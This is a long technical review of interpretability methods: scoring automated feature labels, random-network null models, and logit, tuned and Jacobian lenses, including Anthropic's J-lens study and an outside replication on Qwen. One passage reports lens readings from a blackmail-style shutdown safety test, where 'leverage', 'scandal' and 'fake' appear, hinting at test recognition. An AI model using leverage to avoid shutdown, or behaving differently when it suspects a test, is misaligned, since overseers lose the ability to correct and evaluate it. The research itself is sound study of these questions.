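Much of the later work labels features found by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and scores the labels with methods that take less compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced two methods that are now common, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads a label and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether the marks fit the label. Across 81 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

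A label can score well on one measure and still be bad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures four things separately: whether text written from the label activates the feature, whether natural text containing the concept activates it more than other text, whether its strongest activations are limited to the concept, and whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept. The paper examines labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, produced by a model tuned for high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than average on the first two measures, and worse on the third. In another example, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had the label "belt".

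The scores also depend on which passages the researchers draw. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while changing the text collection, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the labels, or the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. With simulation or detection scoring, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random lists would. Average scores changed much less, so readers would not see this in a paper that reports only averages. Some features may be specific to one kind of text, like BERT's neurons, but that can't easily explain why the rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both broad collections.

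Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that high scores are possible without reading the label. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing results for GPT-2 small. By Chen's reconstruction, the software that prepared these tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive, but only 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks, given the number used in inactive passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

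The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen made the marks equally common in both kinds of passage, the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. On newly cut passages, a commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right label, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. Labels therefore carry information, but a score is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would get. OpenAI's data have a similar weakness. In a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160, while predicting the same value for every token in the five top excerpts, and zero elsewhere, averaged 0.227.

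### Checking a label

The check that takes the least computation is to read passages from the whole activation range, which needs no further computation once the activations are on disk. But it makes labelling harder. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from examples across the range were more accurate for weak activations than labels written from top examples, but were less specific, worse at ruling out inactive passages, and sometimes too broad to be useful.

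Checking a neuron's label on a second text collection requires another run through the model, and the collection should differ from the first in genre as well as source. A label that holds for questions but not for novels may still be useful if that restriction is stated.

Near-miss examples take more thought, because the researcher must work out what else could explain the pattern. For the "recipes" neuron, the researcher could write a childhood memory of baking that contains no commands, and instructions for topping up a car's coolant. The label predicts a high value for the first and a low value for the second, and both would be wrong. EleutherAI, an open research group, points out that simulation rarely includes such cases. If a feature responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still score well.

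*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates this step with an AI agent. The agent tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the label. In one case it changed a label from "knowledge and understanding expressions" about technology to informal French. A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model behind the agent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when four revised labels compete with one original, a revised one will come first 80% of the time even if all five are equally good.

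Blind labelling requires people. Bolukbasi and colleagues judged 87 sets twice, which would take nearly three hours at a minute per set. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note that crowdsourced ratings can be noisy and expensive, and that earlier studies only tested whether a label matched the top inputs. Language models are cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 for simulation. But language models also need controls, such as shuffled labels and Chen's counting rule.

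Top examples are still worth reading. They are quick to find, and they matter more than their number suggests. In Oikarinen and Weng's image network, the top 0.2% of images accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's effect, over seven times their share. Some neurons may also be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for neurons that promote one particular next word. It studied them with prompts from several parts of the Pile, but left activations below the maximum range for later work. Huang and colleagues, whose results were the most damaging to GPT-4's explanations, still consider those explanations useful for exploring hypotheses. The researcher needed the label "recipes", even though it was wrong, to know which near-misses to write.

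## Meaningful-looking results from untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what those people were feeling. They used an analysis that was standard at the time, which tested each small volume of the salmon's brain separately. Some volumes were statistically significant predictors of the emotions because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

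*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a BERT that has random weights and has had no training, so it can't have learned to recognise sentiment. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, averages each layer's vectors over the tokens of a sentence, and finds the averages' principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Some components correlate, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review is positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations, also predicts the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

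### Thirty false alarms in 600 tests

The correlations have the same cause as the salmon's. Suppose researchers test 50 components in each of 12 layers, and none of them has anything to do with sentiment. At the 5% level, 600 × 0.05 = 30 components will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that none passes is 0.95⁶⁰⁰, or about one in 23 trillion. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests:

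| | Threshold | Correlation needed with 300 sentences | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.05 | 0.11 | 30 | almost certain |
| Bonferroni | 0.000083 | 0.225 | 0.05 | at most 5% |

The correction also discards some real effects. A correlation of 0.2 in 300 sentences would arise by chance only about once in 2,000 tests, but it doesn't reach the new threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass, rather than the chance of even one.

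Each layer of a real network adds to what it receives, so a chance correlation in one layer tends to reappear in the next. The expected number of false alarms is still 30, but they tend to occur in consecutive layers, which makes them look more convincing than scattered ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately omits the correction for multiple testing and says its correlations would probably not survive one. Exploration makes the correction harder to apply because nobody knows how many tests to count. The researcher who sorted prompts by the 768 coordinates of one GPT-2 layer could expect about 38 of them to correlate with question marks by chance. The researcher would also have noticed a coordinate that was high for insults or for French, and each such possibility adds another 768 tests.

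### Far above chance, but no better than a random network

The probe's success is not due to chance, so more data would only make it more certain. A random BERT has one fixed embedding for "awful", and its layers scramble that embedding in much the same way each time the word occurs. The average vector of a review therefore keeps a trace of its words, and the probe can pick up the sentiment already in the text by learning that the trace of "awful" goes with bad reviews.

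The same probe on random networks is therefore a better baseline than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this comparison for three tasks, using 100 random networks for each. In classifying 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The gap between the trained and random networks tended to grow in later layers, so a larger sample or a different probe might still show a significant difference. In labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the embeddings.

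The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were random. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe after the random layers explained about 38%. The probe did better after the trained layers than after the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, but this figure is large only because the random networks differed so little from one another. Most of the geographic information that the probe could read was already in the embeddings, so the model had learned it in training, but the layers had added little.

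The same thing happens with models of brain-wave recordings. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates them by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5. A pretrained model reached 0.836 at telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, and a copy with random weights reached 0.835. On another dataset, the random copy did better than the pretrained model (0.667 against 0.570). On a third, pretraining clearly helped, raising AUROC from 0.691 to 0.793.

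### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier raise the same question on a much larger scale. They rest on the idea that a layer represents more concepts than it has coordinates, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition. An SAE tries to recover the directions. From an activation vector x it computes

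z = f(Wx + b), and then x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

where f sets most of the values z to zero. The part that computes z is the encoder, and the directions d make up the decoder. Each pair of a value zⱼ and a direction dⱼ is one feature. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make x̂ close to x. To keep z sparse, it either adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the values or keeps only the k largest.

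Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had coordinates (262,144 for the largest model) and kept 32 of them active at each token. They compared the trained models with several altered versions. One replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix. Another kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, and a third used the model before its first training step. As a control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

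Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens described earlier. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained versions. Measures of how well x̂ reconstructs x were broadly similar for the trained and randomised models.

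The features themselves differed. For each one, Heap and colleagues measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

| Version | Explanation scores in the largest model | Spread over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | high | increases in later layers |
| Randomised | about as high | low throughout |
| Control | near chance | high throughout |

Features from random networks usually responded to one token or a few. One, from the twentieth layer of a fully randomised model, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's description of it was nouns for people or entities that have authority over something. The trained model also had single-token features, including one for "Security", but only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

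### Why random networks have such features

The features could be explained in the randomised models, which had consistent embeddings, but not in the control, which had trained weights and inconsistent embeddings. This suggests that the score depends more on a word always entering the network as the same vector than on the network having learned anything. The residual stream helps to carry that vector through the layers.

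Text is also sparse: any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics. Suppose the input vectors have the form x = Dz + ε, where z is mostly zeros, the columns of D are directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD, but the same few entries of z remain active. An SAE can therefore find sparse structure in the output that was already present in the input.

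Real networks also contain nonlinear functions, which the equation leaves out. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network and found that an SAE could then reconstruct them more sparsely than before. When they passed pure noise and structured data through such a network, the noise looked almost as sparse as the data. Random networks may therefore create some of the apparent structure as well as preserve structure already in their inputs. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

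### What users of the method replied

Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and some readers took it as a judgment on the whole method. Users of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) responded in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter attributed the similar scores for trained and random networks to single-token features, which are the easiest to explain because a language model only has to look for the token. The commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had run a random-weights control in 2023, on a model with one layer. That control had produced single-token features for words such as "file" and "nature", and Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training creates structure beyond the distribution of tokens. The same commenter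 had earlier described a feature that tracks position in the text, and argued that an SAE trained on a random transformer would not contain one.

These arguments agree with the entropy measurements, and the paper's later title identifies the metrics as the problem. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones. But their result does mean that researchers cannot cite a high average explanation score as evidence that features reflect learned computation.

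Scoring features without descriptions wouldn't necessarily help. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed people four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. People were right 64% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and language models ranked the features similarly. This test separates the quality of a feature from the quality of its description. But a feature for "Stark" should make the task trivial, because the passages are marked to show which tokens activate it. Paulo and Belrose did not test random networks.

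Board games allow a sharper test because researchers can compute the true state of the board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Karvonen and colleagues of transformers trained on chess moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best SAEs scored 0.48 for covering properties of the board and 0.85 for reconstructing it. With a random transformer, they scored 0.11 and 0.01. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because any particular concept appears rarely in text, so sparse structure tends to correspond to meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight's fork is not necessarily rare.

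*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in a model's raw dimensions without training an SAE, also found a clear difference between trained and random models. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, and the random ones scored 0.60 to 0.68. None of 175 features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75 in random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in a random Mistral. The paper used one random seed per model.

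### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with the twelfth layer of Gemma 2 2B, where each SAE had 73,728 features. They fixed the directions d at random values in one version and the encoder weights at random values in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let each direction move during training only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

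The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones. Explanations of their features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90, and they reconstructed 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85%. They did at least as well on causal editing, in which researchers replace features of "Paris" with features of "Tokyo" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak.

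However, soft-frozen directions are far from random. At a cosine of 0.8, 64% of a direction's squared length comes from its starting point, and training can change the other 36%. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a soft-frozen direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to its starting point. The fully fixed versions did clearly worse on most measures. The SAE with fixed random directions reconstructed 58% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.62 on causal editing, against 0.72–0.74. When the encoder was fixed, only about 30% of features had explanation scores above 0.7. Shi and colleagues point out that even these SAEs had other parts that training could adjust.

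Fixed random directions did as well as trained ones on one standard benchmark, which measures how accurately the best single feature indicates a concept such as positive sentiment (both scored 0.70). Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features, since among tens of thousands some will match a concept by chance. Some voxels in the salmon's brain scan appeared active for the same reason. However, Shi and colleagues report that random directions did much worse than trained ones at controlling one specific behaviour of GPT-2 small.

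The small gaps are also hard to interpret because the measurements are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a widely used set of SAE tests, advised against using two of them, and found the others noisier than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues' explanation scores come from a single run.

Their most direct evidence comes from artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They built vectors with 100 coordinates, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. One common kind of SAE reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another kind, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other three kinds found 7–9%, mostly the common ones. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features are right. Korznikov and colleagues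 present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and leave open whether the method itself is sound.

A random control can also narrow a claim without overturning it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the effects of supervised fine-tuning on a model's activations. The effects were still detectable with a set of random directions, so detecting them does not depend on the features the SAE learned. The control used only one random set, as the paper notes.

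### Choosing a null model

A random network is one example of a null model, a comparison system known to lack the structure in question. Different null models remove different things:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | architecture, tokeniser, text | Does the result need training at all? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | what the embeddings contain | Do the layers add anything? |
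| One layer reinitialised | the rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what that layer learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | all lengths and angles | Are the individual coordinates special? |
| Early checkpoint | architecture and a little training | Does the result need the full training run? |
| Shuffled labels | the activations | Are activations and labels related at all? |
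| Model trained on other text | architecture and training method | Does the content of the training text matter? |

A badly chosen null model can make a test meaningless. Rotating the activations, for example, is no use for testing an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated the same way to give the same result. Rotation does suit claims about single neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran much the same test when they compared BERT's neurons with random directions and found patterns in both.

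Shuffling the labels is often too weak a test. The random BERT would pass it, because the words of a review predict its sentiment. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found that every concept it tested passed a shuffling test, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that all of the concepts share. It therefore compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on different equations. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses small language models to predict brain responses, also includes a comparison with random weights, but its main comparison is between models trained on children's stories and models trained on code.

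### Running the test and reporting it

To run the test, a researcher chooses a number T that measures how good the finding is, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then repeats the entire analysis on B null models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of null models with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both the numerator and the denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen significance level, however few random networks are used. But with fewer networks, the lowest possible p-value is higher. It is 0.048 with 20 networks and 0.0099 with 100.

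This becomes a problem when there are many tests. Applying the Bonferroni threshold for 600 components would take 11,999 random networks. It is more practical to search all 600 components in each random network and keep only the largest correlation. If the largest correlation in the trained network exceeds the largest from each of 20 random networks, then p is 0.048 for the whole search. "The entire analysis" has to include any such search. A researcher who picks the best layer of the trained model but uses a fixed layer of the random ones gives the trained model an unfair advantage.

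The paper argues that such tests need not take much computation, since nobody has to retrain the language model and some null models take a single forward pass or less. SAEs are an exception, because each one that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one processor. At that rate, 20 null models for a single layer would take 240 hours.

The paper also recommends that researchers say which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, what kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured error, and how much error remains. They should give the uncertainty across random seeds, datasets and choices of analysis, name their null models, and state whether the claim is about prediction, causes or mechanism. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them.

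Beating random networks shows that training made a difference, but the paper calls this a low bar. A feature can beat every random network and still have the wrong label or play no part in the model's answers. The difference may also be uninteresting. For example, trained LLaMA2 models have massive activations, and a random copy without them could differ on almost any measure based on variance, whatever concept the researcher was studying. The test also doesn't show which of several rival explanations of the trained network is right, which the paper considers the deeper problem. Researchers have even fitted causal explanations to random networks.

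The paper exempts exploratory work from its requirements. Even so, repeating a plot on a random network takes minutes. If the same pattern appears, the researcher knows to look for its source in the text, the tokeniser or the architecture before attributing it to training.

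## Reading words from a model's middle layers

Neurons and SAE features need labels, and the labels are often wrong. A lens skips this step by translating the activation at any layer and token of a prompt into a ranked list of tokens from the model's own vocabulary. Researchers can therefore explore a model without deciding beforehand what to look for, but it is less clear what these lists are evidence of.

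### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. A transformer normally applies its final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U only after the last layer. The logit lens applies them to h(ℓ), the residual-stream vector after an earlier layer ℓ:

softmax(W_U · norm(h(ℓ)))

The result is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, tries this on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top words are vague continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is interesting because it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

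The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that this assumption becomes less accurate farther from the last layer, that the lens favours some tokens regardless of the input, and that it fails entirely on the BLOOM and OPT models.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which corrects h(ℓ) with a matrix and a constant vector before the output step. They trained a separate correction for each layer to match the model's final prediction, which is a drawback for anyone studying the steps before the answer. For example, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used a prompt that leads to "red" by way of the unstated word "Mars" in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's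 depth onwards.

They found that in the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector, which is the same for every input. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that very common words dominate the tuned lens's early lists, even after the researchers cut those words' training updates a thousandfold. It concludes that the early layers cause this, not the lens. The two findings are compatible, because a common word is the best prediction when an early vector contains little information about the next word.

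### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Instead of training a correction, they measured how a small change in one layer affects the end of the network:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers. The entry in row i and column k is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector rises when coordinate k of the earlier vector rises slightly. For a model the width of GPT-2 small, the table has 768 rows and 768 columns. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which left one matrix per layer. The lens is then

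softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

With the identity matrix in place of J(ℓ), this is the logit lens.

Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages is essential because it largely removes effects that depend on the prompt. For example, strengthening the direction for "spider" makes "eight" more likely in a prompt about legs, and may make "silk" more likely in a prompt about thread. Averaging should leave the direction's general tendency to make the model write "spider", immediately or later in the text.

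A researcher reads an activation by multiplying it by the matrix, applying the output step, sorting the vocabulary by score and listing the top ten or so tokens. On the Gemma prompt, *J-Space* found "spiders" in the list by layer 21 and at the top from layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. In Anthropic's model Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found mostly noise in the first third of the layers and the next token in the last few. They call the layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth the "workspace".

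### What open-ended reading found in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply". While it wrote the five numbers, the lists contained "halfway" and "done", as well as "thoughts", "AI" and "consciousness". They also asked it to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle of "crookedly", the lists for earlier layers contained "arithmetic", and those for later layers contained "nine" and then "seven".

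They also read the model's activations during a known safety test, in which Claude plays an assistant with access to company email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While Claude processed the emails about the affair, the lists contained "leverage" and "scandal". The lists from early in the prompt also contained "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised the test.

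These words are striking, but there are many lists to choose from. A 400-token prompt read at 25 layers gives 10,000 lists, one for each token at each layer. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and the lists were random, any given token would appear in the top ten about once. Gurnee and colleagues picked 28 tokens that suggest a test, including "fake", "mock" and "benchmark", from all the tokens that reached the top 20 at any layer and position in six versions of the scenario. In random lists for one 400-token prompt, those 28 tokens would appear in the top ten about 28 times in total.

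Real lists aren't random, and neighbouring ones resemble each other, so this is only a warning about scale. The copying experiment has a better control, in which Claude copied the sentence without a second task and the target concept almost never reached the top of a list. The concept appeared more often when Claude was told to ignore it than with no instruction, though much less often than when Claude had to think about it.

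### Four separate claims

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, and published the replies of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, separates four claims that readers could easily accept or reject together:

| Claim | Nanda's verdict |
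|---|---|
| Models store intermediate results in a "cognitive space" | persuaded |
| The logit lens and J-lens both find this space, and the J-lens does so better | persuaded |
| The J-lens is useful in practice, for example in safety audits | somewhat persuaded |
| The space is analogous to a global workspace | no strong opinion |

The last claim refers to a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

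Word lists alone don't strongly support any of these claims, because a word can be readable from an activation even if the model never uses that information. The evidence for the claims comes mainly from interventions.

### Swaps and ablations

Each token has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is its row in the matrix W_U · J(ℓ). To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues took the two tokens' vectors v₁ and v₂ and found the amounts a and b for which a·v₁ + b·v₂ comes closest to the activation h. They then exchanged the amounts:

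h ← h + (b − a)·v₁ + (a − b)·v₂

The swap leaves everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 before the swap and 6 after it. Each of 50 such prompts requires one unstated step. Swapping that step produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

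If the vectors stand for concepts that many parts of the model can use, the same swap should work for many questions. Replacing the vector for France with the one for China changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

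Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether these vectors matter more than the rest of the activation. For 90 prompts, they computed a vector for the unstated step without using the lens, by taking the difference between average activations. They split this vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The combination typically accounted for 10–15% of the vector's variance. They use the term J-space for activations that can be written as such small combinations.

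| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

In the ablations, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the prompts with an unstated step fell to nearly zero. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely dropped, but translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. In a related experiment, the researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of Spanish with that of French while it processed a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor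 Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing doesn't. This claim is hard to refute as it stands, because they admit they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if the model can still do it with the J-space ablated, but under that definition no result could count against the claim. A real test would have independent judges sort the tasks into flexible and automatic before the ablation.

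### A simpler explanation for France and Paris

A successful swap doesn't prove the model took two steps. Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Suppose the vector for Paris is roughly the vector for France plus a general direction for capital cities. The model could then compute "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add the two, without going from France to Paris. Swapping France for China would replace the French part with a Chinese one, and the sum would be Beijing.

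If this explanation is right, swapping Paris for Beijing directly should work about as well as swapping the countries, and in the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the unstated step took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. Swaps of the unstated step also had a larger effect in the middle layers, which persuaded Nanda that the simpler explanation is unlikely. The comparison of effect sizes includes only trials where the swap succeeded.

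Arithmetic gives further evidence against the simpler explanation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first, then 42 at a later layer, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments located the steps at the same depths. Nanda gives particular weight to the fact that vectors obtained without the lens agreed with its results.

### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Outsiders can't repeat experiments on Claude's activations. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, therefore fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. They used 25 passages and left out the first four tokens of each, whose vectors are unusually long. Their results were mixed:

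| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Prompts with typing errors | replicated |
| Associations | low scores, but counted as a success after the team read examples |
| Swapping the item that the model has chosen to name | weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | moderate success |
| Blocks of layers with similar J-lens vectors | present, but less clean |
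| Facts with an unstated step | weak effect; swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhymed poetry | failed |
| Arithmetic | failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold on Qwen. The failures may be due to experimenter mistakes or a weaker model, and the facts may have been too easy, with too many pairs like France and Paris. But poetry and arithmetic are among the Claude results that Nanda found most convincing, and for the facts, a prediction from the simpler explanation came true on Qwen. The best evidence for a space of intermediate results therefore still comes from models whose internals only Anthropic can inspect. To test Nanda's account of the facts, one could write prompts in which the intermediate result and the answer have unrelated vectors, check that Qwen can solve them, and compare the two swaps again.

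### Chinese phrases that ask what a sentence means

Qwen's vocabulary contains whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. While exploring, the team noticed four of these in the lists, meaning "what meaning", "this sentence" and, in two wordings, "what does it mean". They appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", a line that could be prose or verse, and "song" or "poem" appeared soon after. They were also common after crossword clues, puns and gibberish, and rarer in Wikipedia articles. Nanda calls them interpretative meta-tokens and suspects they represent a decision to work out what kind of text this is.

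To test this, the researchers subtracted the tokens' vectors from the activations. Normally, Qwen explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". After the subtraction, it recommended eggs as a nutritious breakfast. Across six prompts with 50 completions each, Qwen recognised puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often. But the researchers had picked the prompts because the tokens were prominent there, and they tuned the strength of the subtraction for each prompt. Setting the vectors' contribution to zero, a gentler intervention, had little effect.

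The J-lens finds words that an activation makes more likely later in the text, so the four phrases may only reflect a pattern in Qwen's training data. Chinese web pages may often quote an obscure English sentence and then ask what it means, and Qwen might have learned to predict this question without using it to interpret anything. One could check how often the four phrases follow such sentences in Chinese text, and whether a Qwen-sized model trained on little Chinese shows equivalent phrases. Nanda presents the finding as preliminary and says the team has not ruled out all other explanations.

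### Losing to the logit lens on GPT-2

A self-described beginner compared the J-lens and the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium. The code passed two checks. With the identity matrix it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched the actual effects of small changes. For 60 prompts, the tester recorded how high each lens ranked the model's most probable next token. The J-lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens ranked it higher at only one of 23 layers, where the two ranks were 220 and 221. The J-lens was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens. On GPT-2 small it gave them several thousand times less probability than the logit lens did.

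The tester then looked for artefacts. The output step that both lenses share adds a fixed bias to each token's score, and this bias correlated at 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Common tokens therefore get good ranks whatever the activation contains. Without the bias, the logit lens's median rank at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. Random guessing would give a median rank of about 25,000. The J-lens still performed worse than the logit lens at every layer.

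Judged by rank alone, it seemed to do better at 7 of the 11 layers when the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each matrix. But the top five tokens were now all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts. Most of the remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's dimensions with massive activations.

This test was careful, but it largely measured something the J-lens isn't for. Gurnee and colleagues report that on Sonnet 4.5, too, the J-lens is worse than the logit lens at matching the next-token prediction. They measured success by whether a lens finds a known intermediate word, and the J-lens won on all six sets of prompts, though only narrowly on two. The poor predictions of later tokens are harder to dismiss, because the averaged Jacobian includes effects on later tokens, but predicting text is still a different task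 from finding intermediate steps.

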